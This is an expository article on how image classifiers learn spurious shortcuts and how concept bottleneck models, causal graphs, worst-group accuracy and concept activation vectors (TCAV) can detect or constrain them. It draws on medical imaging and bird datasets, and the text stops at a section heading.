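# Detecting Spurious Learning Through Concepts, and Constraining It with Causal Knowledge

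## Why networks learn spurious correlations and what concepts add

A neural network for classification or grading learns from examples that pair an input, such as an image, with a label. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average error in its predictions, so the network can learn any regularity that lowers this error, whether or not it is relevant to the intended task. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not where the network is later used. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated feature that a network relies on to predict. A network may not rely on a spurious correlation in its training data, so finding one there does not show that the network has a shortcut.

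The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects cases from many fields, including diagnostic networks that depended on hospital identifiers, image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, and a model of sheet-metal quality that tracked production speed instead of the applied forces. Some researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces.

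*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) uses the grading of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays as an example. Suppose patients who have trouble walking more often have their X-ray taken with a mobile scanner. Traces of that scanner in the image then predict severe arthritis, and a network may learn to base its grades partly on those traces as well as on the knee. Its grades then go wrong when the images come from a different machine.

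The case is hypothetical, but knee X-rays do carry this kind of trace. A network in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) identified the clinical centre that an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy, using images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US collection. According to Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study, networks in Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) even "predicted" from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. These results show that the traces exist and that networks learn them easily, though not that an arthritis grader uses them.

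Spurious correlations have two broad origins. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the dataset through selection alone. In either case, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Someone who wants to classify habitats should use the water and ignore the bird. No statistic computed from the images can determine which feature is intended, so a person has to specify it.

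Veitch and colleagues also formally defined the requirement that a variable should not matter to a predictor. If X is the input and S is that variable, X(s) is the input one would have seen had S taken the value s, with all else unchanged. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, apart from cases of probability zero. In the knee example, an invariant model would give the same patient the same grade at the same moment on either scanner. Its grades can still correlate with scanner type across patients, because sicker patients get the mobile scanner more often.

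Nobody can check this directly from ordinary records, because the hospital has only one image per visit and never its counterfactual version. Veitch and colleagues derived consequences of invariance that can be checked in observed data. If the label causes the input (an author's opinion causes the text of a review), an invariant predictor's output must be independent of S among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label and only a common cause links S to the label, the output must be independent of S across all examples. These two conditions generally conflict, so choosing the right test requires knowing the causal structure. A predictor that fails the right test is not invariant, but one that passes may still depend on S.

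### Why accuracy on similar data cannot reveal a shortcut

The usual check on a network is its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. If the mobile scanner was correlated with severe arthritis in the training images, it will be in the held-out images too, so a network that predicts severity from the scanner used scores well on both.

A linear example from Wang and colleagues makes this exact. Let C be a known sign of disease, such as the size of a bone spur, let U be a genuine sign that nobody has named, and let S be the scanner variable. The true label is Y = C + U. In the training data C equals S in every example, while U varies separately. Now fit a weighted sum aC + bU + dS. Because S = C, the sum equals (a + d)C + bU, and it matches Y exactly whenever b = 1 and a + d = 1. Writing t for the weight on S gives the whole family of perfect fits:

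(1 − t)C + U + tS, for any number t.

The predictor ignores the scanner when t = 0 and the bone spur when t = 1. All of these predictors have zero error on the training set and on any test set in which C still equals S.

The data therefore don't determine t, and a common tie-breaker is to choose the smallest weights. The sum of squared weights, (1 − t)² + 1 + t², reaches its minimum of 1.5 at t = 0.5, compared with 2 for the predictor that ignores the scanner. Gradient descent from zero weights also reaches t = 0.5, because C and S are identical columns of data and every update changes their weights equally.

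Let S change sign at test time and take a patient with C = 1, S = −1 and U = 0. The true value is 1. The prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. In general, when S = −C the predictor is off by 2t times C, so only t = 0 survives. More training data of the same kind would not have helped, since every new row would again have C equal to S. What would help is a set of examples in which the two differ, or somebody's knowledge that the scanner does not belong in the formula. (A penalty on the weights can push the fit towards t = 0, once somebody has marked C as the legitimate variable.)

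The tie in this example exists only because C and S correlate perfectly. Wang and colleagues note that when S is not a linear combination of C and U, the best linear fit is unique and, with enough data, puts no weight on S. Real networks learn shortcuts even when the correlation is well below perfect, so there must be other causes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists several. Training tends to favour the feature that is easier to learn, and a blue background is often easier than the shape of a beak. The genuine feature may also be noisier. If the network can detect bone spurs only roughly but can identify the scanner perfectly, the scanner adds information about the label and gets some weight even with unlimited data. Large networks can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, so they can fit the training data without learning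 a better feature.

### The test beds and worst-group accuracy

Most evidence on shortcuts comes from image datasets in which researchers planted the correlation, so they know what the shortcut is and can break the correlation at test time.

| Test bed | Label | What goes with the label in training | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background, for 95% of each class | Each class appears equally often on both backgrounds |
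| CUB with image noise | One of 200 bird species | The level of noise in the image | The added noise is gone |
| TravelingBirds (CUB with new backgrounds) | One of 200 bird species | The kind of place in the background | Each species gets a different kind of place |
| Colored MNIST | Class of a handwritten digit | The digit's colour | Colour stops matching the class or points to a wrong one |
| MIMIC-CXR | Edema (excess fluid in the lungs) | The patient's sex | The correlation weakens, vanishes or reverses |

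Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of lakes, oceans and forests. The training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. To score a network, they divide the images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, which gives four groups for Waterbirds. They compute the accuracy within each group, and the lowest is the *worst-group accuracy*.

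A hypothetical classifier that uses only the background shows why this number is useful. It would correctly classify 95% of images drawn in the training proportions, 50% of the balanced test images, and none of the waterbirds on land.

A real network falls in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for about 1.2% of it, and a network could get every one of them wrong and lose little more than a percentage point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, since it was 100% in every group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average fell only to 93.8%, while the worst group fell to 6.7%. Worst-group accuracy for "the standard model" therefore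 depends heavily on how it was trained, so comparisons across papers need some care.

The birds themselves provide enough information for a network to do much better. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% accuracy in the worst group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists its worst-group accuracy as 91.4% and its average as 93.5%. But group DRO requires a background label for every training image, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut and recorded it.

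Two flaws of Waterbirds matter when the differences between methods are small. Its validation set, which researchers use to tune their settings, has balanced backgrounds, but a practitioner with skewed data would lack such a set. Some of its labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies three species labeled "waterbird" that should be labeled "landbird".

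The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. CUB also includes 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as beak colour, which make it the most convenient dataset for work with concepts. Wang and colleagues added a different level of noise to its images depending on the species, to mimic birds that are hard to photograph in the wild. A standard network scored 75.7% on test images with the same noise pattern but 55.8% on clean ones, a drop of about 20 points that the first test alone would not have revealed.

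Colored MNIST tints the digits in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, so that colour correlates with class. Versions differ in the number of classes and the strength of that correlation. The task is easy and quick to run, so success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on harder images.

MIMIC-CXR consists of hospital chest X-rays with their radiology reports. Although the images are clinical, Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation between male sex and edema. They discarded some of the women with edema and some of the men without it until the correlation reached 0.65. They then tested on samples in which it ranged from −1 to 1, and every method they tried did markedly worse as the correlation reversed.

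### Concepts, bottlenecks, graphs and interventions

Worst-group accuracy detects a shortcut only if someone has already identified it and labeled it in the test set. It also doesn't show what the network uses instead. Concepts let researchers examine many candidate features at once, in words a radiologist or a birder would use.

A *concept* is a variable that has a meaning people share and can be read from the input, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour". A *concept label* records its value for one example. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also requires a concept to be directly relevant to the task. That is too narrow for work on shortcuts, where a concept such as "water background" matters because it should be irrelevant to the task.

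A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) makes the prediction pass through the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied a version in which an *encoder* g maps the input x to predicted concept values and a *head* f maps those values to the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For the knee, the encoder estimates ten graded findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the head turns them into a severity grade. Training requires concept labels as well as ordinary labels, but using the trained model requires neither. One can train the two parts separately, train the head on the encoder's output, or train both together on a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error. On knees, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441. On CUB, it misclassified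 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and the other two training schemes did worse, at about 24%.

In the linear example, a bottleneck that contains only C cannot use S, so it predicts correctly for the patient with the reversed scanner. But it cannot use U either. If U averages zero and is unrelated to C, the model predicts 1 for a patient with C = 1 and U = 1, whose true value is 2. The noisy CUB images show the same trade-off. The bottleneck scored 71.6% with the noise pattern, a little below the standard network, and 72.8% without it, 17 points above the standard network. However, Wang and colleagues had trained the encoder on images whose noise was unrelated to species, which kept the shortcut out of the concepts.

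TravelingBirds is a harder test because the encoder also learns from images whose backgrounds give away the species. Koh and colleagues found that after the backgrounds changed, the standard network misclassified 62.7% of birds and the jointly trained bottleneck 48.2%. Their explanation is that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and correlates less with any one of them. The bottleneck's error was lower than the standard network's but still far above its 19.9% on ordinary CUB images, and its concept error was about twice as high as on those images. The encoder presumably relied on backgrounds to some extent too. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

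Ordinary networks have no concept layer, though researchers can search their hidden layers for a direction that tracks a concept.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In the graph that Wang and colleagues draw for the knee, an arrow runs from scanner type to the diagnostically irrelevant parts of the image, but none runs from scanner type to the bone spur or to the severity of the disease. A dashed line between scanner type and the disease signs marks an association that may not hold. The missing arrows are the most informative part of the graph. They represent the claim, made by people who know about knees and scanners, that using a different scanner would not change the bone spur.

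An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas observation only records its existing value. Koh and colleagues use swelling to distinguish two kinds of intervention. Even if swollen knees usually go with severe arthritis, intervening in the world by making a healthy knee swell would not give the patient arthritis. But editing the predicted value of "swelling" inside a bottleneck model may well change the predicted grade, because the head can use swelling as a predictor whether or not it is a cause. The edit measures what the model uses and is no evidence about the causes of arthritis. Such edits can also correct mistakes. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted findings with the recorded true values, the typical error on knees fell from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

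With a concept layer, an expert can check which concepts a model uses and whether domain knowledge permits them. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention* also aims to use concept layers this way.

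## Listing the concepts and drawing the causal graph

Before an expert can compare a model's concepts with domain knowledge, someone has to write that knowledge down as a list of concepts and a causal graph over them. The list names the concepts to look for inside the model. The graph determines which of those concepts the model may use and which associations should appear in the data.

### Sorting the variables

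Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend starting with the history of the dataset. Researchers should first find out how the images were collected and labeled. They should then ask whether the image causes the label or the reverse, how future patients and scanners may differ from those in the dataset, and how patients got into the dataset, before drawing the full diagram.

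The causal direction between image and label depends on where the label came from, so it is easy to get wrong. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labeled. If the edit could have changed the label, the image causes the label. A dermatologist who looks at a photograph of a mole and writes "suspicious" might have written something else after an edit. A biopsy result would have stayed the same, because it reflects the cancer itself, which also gave the mole its appearance. Two labels for the same photograph can therefore have opposite causal directions. The direction is harder to determine for labels taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

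Knee grades have the same ambiguity. A grade that a radiologist reads off the X-ray is an effect of the image, but the actual state of the joint is a cause of it. Suppose the label is the state of the joint. The candidate concepts are whatever experts look for, plus anything else that differs between patients and could affect the image. A short list might contain past injury, bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space, swelling, gout and scanner type. Past injury is a cause of arthritis, so an arrow runs from injury to arthritis. Bone spurs, a narrowed joint space and swelling are effects, so arrows run from arthritis to each of them. In this simplified picture, gout is unrelated to arthritis but also makes knees swell, so an arrow runs from gout to swelling. Scanner type is a nuisance variable, which the experts want the model to ignore.

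Patients who walk badly get the mobile scanner, so scanner type is also an indirect effect of the disease. It still counts as a nuisance because one of the steps linking them is a hospital routine, which may differ at another hospital. Bone spurs depend on biology, which stays the same when a hospital buys a new machine. A variable's position in the graph is therefore not enough to sort it, and the expert should also note what could change each arrow. *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts variables by position alone, into roots (no arrow in), leaves (no arrow out) and intermediate nodes. This helps with laying out a network, but it would not separate the scanner from the bone spur.

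### Why "use only causes" is often the wrong rule

One appealing rule is to let the model use only the causes of the label, because the probability of the label given all its direct causes stays the same when anything else in the graph changes. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) adds a concern about interpretation. If a model attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to both "smoker" and "cough", a reader might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

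That conclusion would be a mistake about treatment, but a cough is still good evidence for a diagnosis. A disease causes its symptoms, so a diagnostic model has to reason from effects back to their cause. Nearly everything a knee X-ray shows about arthritis is an effect of the disease, so a model limited to causes would have only the patient's history. De Felice and colleagues' implementation keeps only the target's ancestors, the variables whose arrows lead to it, directly or through other variables. They test it on Asia, a small textbook graph of lung disease, with shortness of breath as the target, so lung cancer counts as a cause and is kept. If lung cancer were the target, the same rule would keep only the concept "smoker" and discard X-ray anomalies.

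A better starting point is the label's *Markov blanket*, which consists of its parents (direct causes), its children (direct effects) and its children's other parents. Given the values of these variables, no other variable in the graph adds information about the label. For arthritis, the blanket includes past injury, the three signs and gout.

Gout belongs there, even though it has no connection with arthritis, because it also explains swollen knees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients have arthritis, and that knees swell in 5% of patients with neither disease, 60% with arthritis alone, 80% with gout alone and 90% with both. A swollen knee raises the probability of arthritis from 20% to 75% in a patient without gout, but only to 22% in a patient with gout, because the gout already explains the swelling. A model that ignores gout has to average over the two cases. If 5% of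 a clinic's patients have gout, a swollen knee means a 64% chance of arthritis, but if 40% have it, the chance is only 34%. A model trained in the first clinic would still predict 64% in the second.

Write Y for arthritis, A for past injury, B for swelling and G for gout. Leaving aside the other signs, the graph gives

P(Y | A, B, G) ∝ P(Y | A) × P(B | Y, G),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one". The frequencies of injury and gout do not appear in the formula, so a change in either leaves the predictor correct. It goes wrong only when one of the two factors changes.

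| What changes in the new setting | Causes of the disease | Effects of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Past injuries become more common | Reliable | Reliable if the model also uses past injury |
| The disease becomes more common for an unrecorded reason | Their old link to the disease is off | Informative, but the model needs the new disease rate |
| Another cause of a sign, such as gout, becomes more common | Reliable | Reliable if the model also uses that other cause |
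| The disease shows itself differently in the body | Reliable | Unreliable |
| The scanner changes | Unaffected if they come from records | The sign is the same, but the model may misread it |

Castro and colleagues call a change in the disease's frequency *prevalence shift*. Reweighting the training examples can correct for it if the new rate is known. They call a change in how the disease shows itself *manifestation shift*, and they see no way to correct for it without strong assumptions about the change.

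Variables in the Markov blanket are informative in the current data, but they may not be concepts the model should be permitted to use. For example, if nobody records how well patients walk, the scanner becomes a direct effect of arthritis in the graph of recorded variables, and so enters the blanket. The notes about what could change each arrow are needed to judge whether a variable will stay informative.

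### Two conditions on the concepts

Wang and colleagues state two conditions for a set of concepts C to protect a model against a shortcut variable S:

- *Invariance*: C is counterfactually invariant to S, as a bone spur is to scanner type.
- *Redundancy*: Y is independent of S given C. Among patients with the same bone spurs and other findings, scanner type is no further clue to the severity of the disease.

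If invariance fails, even a model that uses only C depends on S indirectly. In their set-up, C is computed from the image and is usually a network's estimate of the findings. Medical knowledge about knees supports the invariance of the bone spur itself, but an encoder that detects bone spurs partly from traces of the scanner would still violate the condition. The encoders trained on TravelingBirds appeared to rely on backgrounds in a similar way.

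If redundancy fails, using S makes predictions more accurate in the training data, so training rewards the shortcut. In the earlier linear example, where Y = C + U and S always equals C, redundancy holds because fixing C also fixes S. If S equals U instead, it supplies exactly what C lacks, and C + S predicts Y perfectly. The edema experiment had a milder form of this problem. The patient's sex carried information about the label that the concepts did not contain, which is why Wang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy under a reversed correlation inevitable.

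Nobody can test either condition while the shortcut is unknown, because both involve S. Checking redundancy means testing whether the scanner still predicts severity among patients with the same findings, which requires a record of which scanner each patient had. To check invariance, one must know that the scanner is the thing to vary. A hospital that has never suspected its scanners probably won't have prepared for either check. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on domain knowledge, reasoning that established risk factors for a disease are unlikely to encode a shortcut.

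Testing becomes easier once somebody names a candidate, such as scanner type. If scanner type is recorded for a few hundred patients, researchers can check redundancy with an ordinary statistical test. Invariance takes more effort to test, but a hospital could scan some knees on both machines, and researchers working with photographs can add noise and see whether the predicted concepts change.

Concept-based models can still help when these conditions are violated. Wang and colleagues deliberately broke each condition on the CUB bird dataset, by letting the noise pattern into the encoder's training data and, separately, by replacing concepts with random numbers. Their models, which supplement the named concepts with other features learned from the image, still outperformed the alternatives on clean images until the corruption was complete. However, they tested only one planted shortcut, and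 a real one may be harder to avoid learning.

### Testing what the graph implies

Although the conditions on an unknown shortcut are out of reach, a graph of recorded variables has consequences that one can check. They come from three patterns:

- In a *chain*, such as injury → arthritis → bone spur, the two ends are associated, but the association disappears among patients with the same degree of arthritis.
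- In a *fork*, such as bone spur ← arthritis → narrowed joint space, the two effects are associated through their common cause, and holding arthritis fixed again removes the association.
- In a *collider*, such as arthritis → swelling ← gout, the two causes are independent overall but become associated among patients with swollen knees.

Longer paths combine these patterns. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is held fixed, or a collider where neither the common effect nor anything it leads to is held fixed. If the fixed variables block every path between two others, the graph implies that those two are independent given the fixed ones. This rule is called *d-separation*.

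To test a graph, we take each pair of variables with no arrow between them, find a set of variables that blocks every path between the two, and check whether the pair is still associated among examples with the same values for that set. Suppose that in the graph, arthritis severity blocks every path between bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and that of 200 patients with severe arthritis, 160 have bone spurs and 140 have a narrowed joint space. If the two findings were independent among these patients, about 112 would have both (0.8 × 0.7 × 200). If 130 do, the chi-squared statistic is about 48, far above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, and the data contradict the graph.

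The failure does not show which part of the graph is wrong. An arrow may be missing, or an unrecorded variable such as age may affect both signs. The arrows may also be right but the category "severe" too coarse, so that the worst cases within it tend to have both signs. The label then needs finer grades. Even if the graph is correct, 20 such tests at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average. Passing is also weak evidence, because a test on a small sample can miss an association and different graphs can imply the same independences.

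The graph needs a node for how patients entered the dataset, because selection alone can create an association, as the minimum number of reviews did in the film dataset. In a registry that accepts only patients with arthritis or gout, every patient without gout has arthritis. Inclusion in the registry is a collider, and using only the registry's data holds it fixed. Castro and colleagues warn that this kind of bias is hard to undo without knowing how the selection worked. They also note that doctors biopsy a mole only when it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general.

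Leaving out such a node can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. With coloured digits, one correction is to control for colour by comparing only digits of the same colour. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) works through two graphs in which this has opposite effects. If colour and label are associated because the analysis holds a common effect of both fixed, controlling for colour removes the bias. If a hidden common cause links them, colour is a collider between that cause and the image, and controlling for it creates a new association between digit and label. Data on colour and label alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

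### Arrows that data leave undirected

Researchers have long tried to learn the graph from data instead of drawing it, but different graphs can fit the same data equally well. If we observe only arthritis Y and bone spurs B, their joint distribution can always be written as P(Y)P(B | Y), which fits an arrow from Y to B, or as P(B)P(Y | B), which fits the opposite arrow. With three variables, the chain A → B → C, its reverse and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and no other independence. Only the collider A → B ← C differs, because it implies that A and C are independent when B is not given.

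Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. They connect the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two causes have no arrow between them, but they may differ in the direction of other arrows. Determining those directions requires interventions, a known order in time, further assumptions about the form of the relationships, or domain knowledge, such as the fact that bone spurs don't cause a past injury. More data of the same kind is not enough.

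In Zhang and colleagues' method, an algorithm proposes a graph, and domain experts then delete invalid arrows and add ones they can substantiate. De Felice and colleagues use a language model instead of experts. Their pipeline builds the graph for a network that computes each concept from its causes. It begins with Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), an algorithm that starts with no connections, adds those that most improve a score of fit, and then removes any that no longer help. GES leaves a connection undirected when the data do not determine its direction. For each undirected connection, the pipeline retrieves relevant passages from documents and asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether changing the first concept would change the second, the reverse, or neither. It asks ten times and uses the most frequent answer to either direct the connection or delete it.

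De Felice and colleagues tested the pipeline on 10,000 simulated examples from each of five published networks whose true graphs are known. The last three columns count wrong connections. The "ordinary bottleneck" column is for a graph in which every concept is an independent direct cause of the label.

| Network | Variables | True arrows | Ordinary bottleneck | After GES | After the language model |
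|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in human cells) | 11 | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance risk) | 27 | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 56 | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The drop from 17 to 7 on Sachs is the largest gain. De Felice and colleagues also report a weighted error score whose smallest penalty, a fifth of a point, is for a true arrow left undirected. GES scored 3.4 on Sachs, exactly 17 fifths, so it must have found every true connection and directed none of them. The language model brought the score down to 1.83. Since it can only direct or delete connections, this fits one reversed arrow (a third of a point) and six deleted true connections (a quarter each). It got ten arrows right but removed about a third of the true connections.

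For Sachs, the documents came from a local collection that seems to have included the paper behind the network. Without any documents, the pipeline left 12 connections wrong. Looking up published findings is a good way to build a graph, but success at it is weak evidence that the pipeline would work where nobody has published the answer. The gain also depends on the search algorithm. PC, an alternative that tests for conditional independence, left only 10 connections wrong on Sachs by itself, and the language model reduced that to 9.

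The language model did not improve the result on Hailfinder. The average penalty per error there is half a point, more than the penalty for deleting, reversing or failing to direct a true arrow, so GES must have added connections that don't exist. The language model is given only undirected connections, so it cannot remove a false arrow that GES has already directed or restore a true one that GES missed. The human experts in Zhang and colleagues' method can do both. Having the language model judge every pair of variables doesn't solve the problem, at least with this model and prompt, because it got 543 of 666 pairs wrong on Alarm.

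The pipeline's test on coloured digits is the most relevant to shortcuts. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and all the odd digits in the training data were green. GES correctly connected colour with parity, because the two were associated in the data. The language model then deleted the connection. A search algorithm that learns from biased data will tend to include the spurious correlation in the graph, and only knowledge from outside the data can remove it. However, a digit's colour is an easy case for general knowledge, and a shortcut that comes from how a hospital uses its mobile scanner would be harder.

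### Signs that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the list contains the concepts that matter. A chest X-ray model shows how the list can miss one. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021) trained models to find the causes of acute respiratory failure in 1,618 hospital patients. One cause was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. They used heatmaps to see which parts of each image influenced the prediction, and the models appeared to focus on the windpipe (trachea) when they correctly diagnosed COPD.

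A known sign in that area is the saber-sheath trachea. *Efficacy of Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Therapy*, a case report on a 76-year-old man with severe COPD, describes a trachea narrowed from side to side and widened from front to back. Jabbour and colleagues note that this shape can indicate severe obstruction, but that radiologists may report it only when it is pronounced. Wang and colleagues expect that most clinicians, if asked which features a COPD model should use, would name something like over-inflated lungs and omit the trachea. A bottleneck built from such a list could not use the sign.

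The evidence that the model learned this sign is suggestive at best. A heatmap marks a region but does not identify the feature in it, and only 137 of the patients had COPD. The caption to Jabbour and colleagues' example images also mentions the lungs for COPD, not the trachea. The expectation about clinicians is Wang and colleagues' judgement, not a survey result.

The same models focused on pacemakers when they diagnosed heart failure. A clinician's list of signs of heart failure might well omit pacemakers too, but here the omission would be right, because doctors implant them as treatment and a model that depends on them may miss heart failure in patients without pacemakers. If a standard network beats a bottleneck on held-out data, the list has probably left out something predictive, but the extra accuracy could come from either a genuine sign or a shortcut.

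Testing at a second hospital did not show whether the image model relied on spurious cues such as pacemakers. Jabbour and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients with a disease above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With labels based on diagnosis codes and medication at both hospitals, the model scored 0.69 for COPD at the original hospital and 0.81 at the second, and 0.79 and 0.81 for heart failure. Any reliance on pacemakers therefore caused no visible drop, presumably because both hospitals give them to similar patients.

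The graph at least turns the decision about whether to list a concept into a question that a clinician can answer. For the trachea, the clinician has to judge whether the obstruction itself changes the shape of the airway. If it does, the new concept gets an arrow from the disease and is added to the list. For the pacemaker, the path from the disease runs through a doctor's decision to treat, so a newly ill patient won't have a pacemaker yet.

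## Testing a trained network for reliance on a named concept

A list of concepts and a causal graph specify what a model may use, but a trained network may not keep to them. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps could provide only suggestive evidence of whether a network does. More direct tests are possible if somebody can name a concept the network may be wrongly relying on, and can find or make images with and without it. These tests work on an ordinary network, without a concept layer or retraining. In the examples below, the network classifies birds and the suspected concept is usually a water background.

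### Concept activation vectors, step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its *activations*. TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and measures whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class.

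Write f(x) for the activations of image x at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for one class, here "waterbird". The steps are:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as scenes with water, and a set of random images for comparison. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations.
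3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It finds weights v and an offset b such that v · z + b is positive for activations z on the concept's side of a flat boundary and negative on the other side.
4. Scale v to length one. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary (its *normal vector*) and points towards the concept. It is the *concept activation vector* (CAV).
5. For each waterbird image x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. This is the rate at which the waterbird score changes as the activations move along v.
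6. Report the share of waterbird images for which S(x) is positive. This share is the *TCAV score*.
7. Repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Suppose there are only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient ∇h at one image is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the gradient at another image is (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If S is positive for 80 of 100 waterbird images, the TCAV score is 0.8.

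Step 7 is needed because the classifier in step 3 returns a vector for any two sets of images, even random ones. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) adds that the vector depends on which random images are drawn and on chance in the classifier's training. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a slightly different comparison, against the scores of vectors trained with random images in place of concept images. Both comparisons are meant to discard meaningless vectors. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard image network, a "dotted" vector scored high for zebras, and the test in step 7 removed it.

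A direction that passes the test has a consistent influence, but that influence may be tiny. Suppose the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and passes easily. The score doesn't measure the size of the influence either, because it counts only the signs of the derivatives. A network scores 1 whether every derivative is 0.001 or every derivative is 10.

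Counting signs also makes the score unstable for concepts that hardly matter. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that the variance of the vector v shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples, but that this doesn't make the votes stable. If the true derivative is zero, an arbitrarily small error in v still decides the sign of the estimate. In the worst case, the gradient is the same for every image, so all the votes switch together and the score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run. Schnoor and colleagues replace each vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. A derivative near zero then counts as about half a vote. They also recommend using all the examples to fit one vector, instead of the usual practice of splitting them among many.

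### How well the score tracked a planted shortcut

Kim and colleagues checked the method on a shortcut they had built into the data themselves. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each one. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions, so that a network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which each network had learned to use, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. If the accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture.

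The TCAV scores matched the results of this check. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, even the one whose captions were always right, and all four had a high score for the picture concept. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture concept's score. Heatmaps did much worse. Fifty people used heatmaps from two of the networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

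The experiment covers two classes and one kind of shortcut, and its concept images were unusually clean. Kim and colleagues shuffled all the pixels outside the caption before making the caption vector, so the concept "caption" could not include features of a cab. Photographs of lakes collected to represent "water" are less clean because many will also show birds, which could become part of the concept.

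Kim and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on images in which nobody had planted a cue. Using 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, which suggests that the network had learned to recognize dumbbells partly from the people lifting them. In a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade had a fairly high score for the mildest grade of disease. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for mild cases. The high score is consistent with the grading errors, but Kim and colleagues did not remove the aneurysms from the images to see whether the grades would improve.

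### Decodable, sensitive, causal

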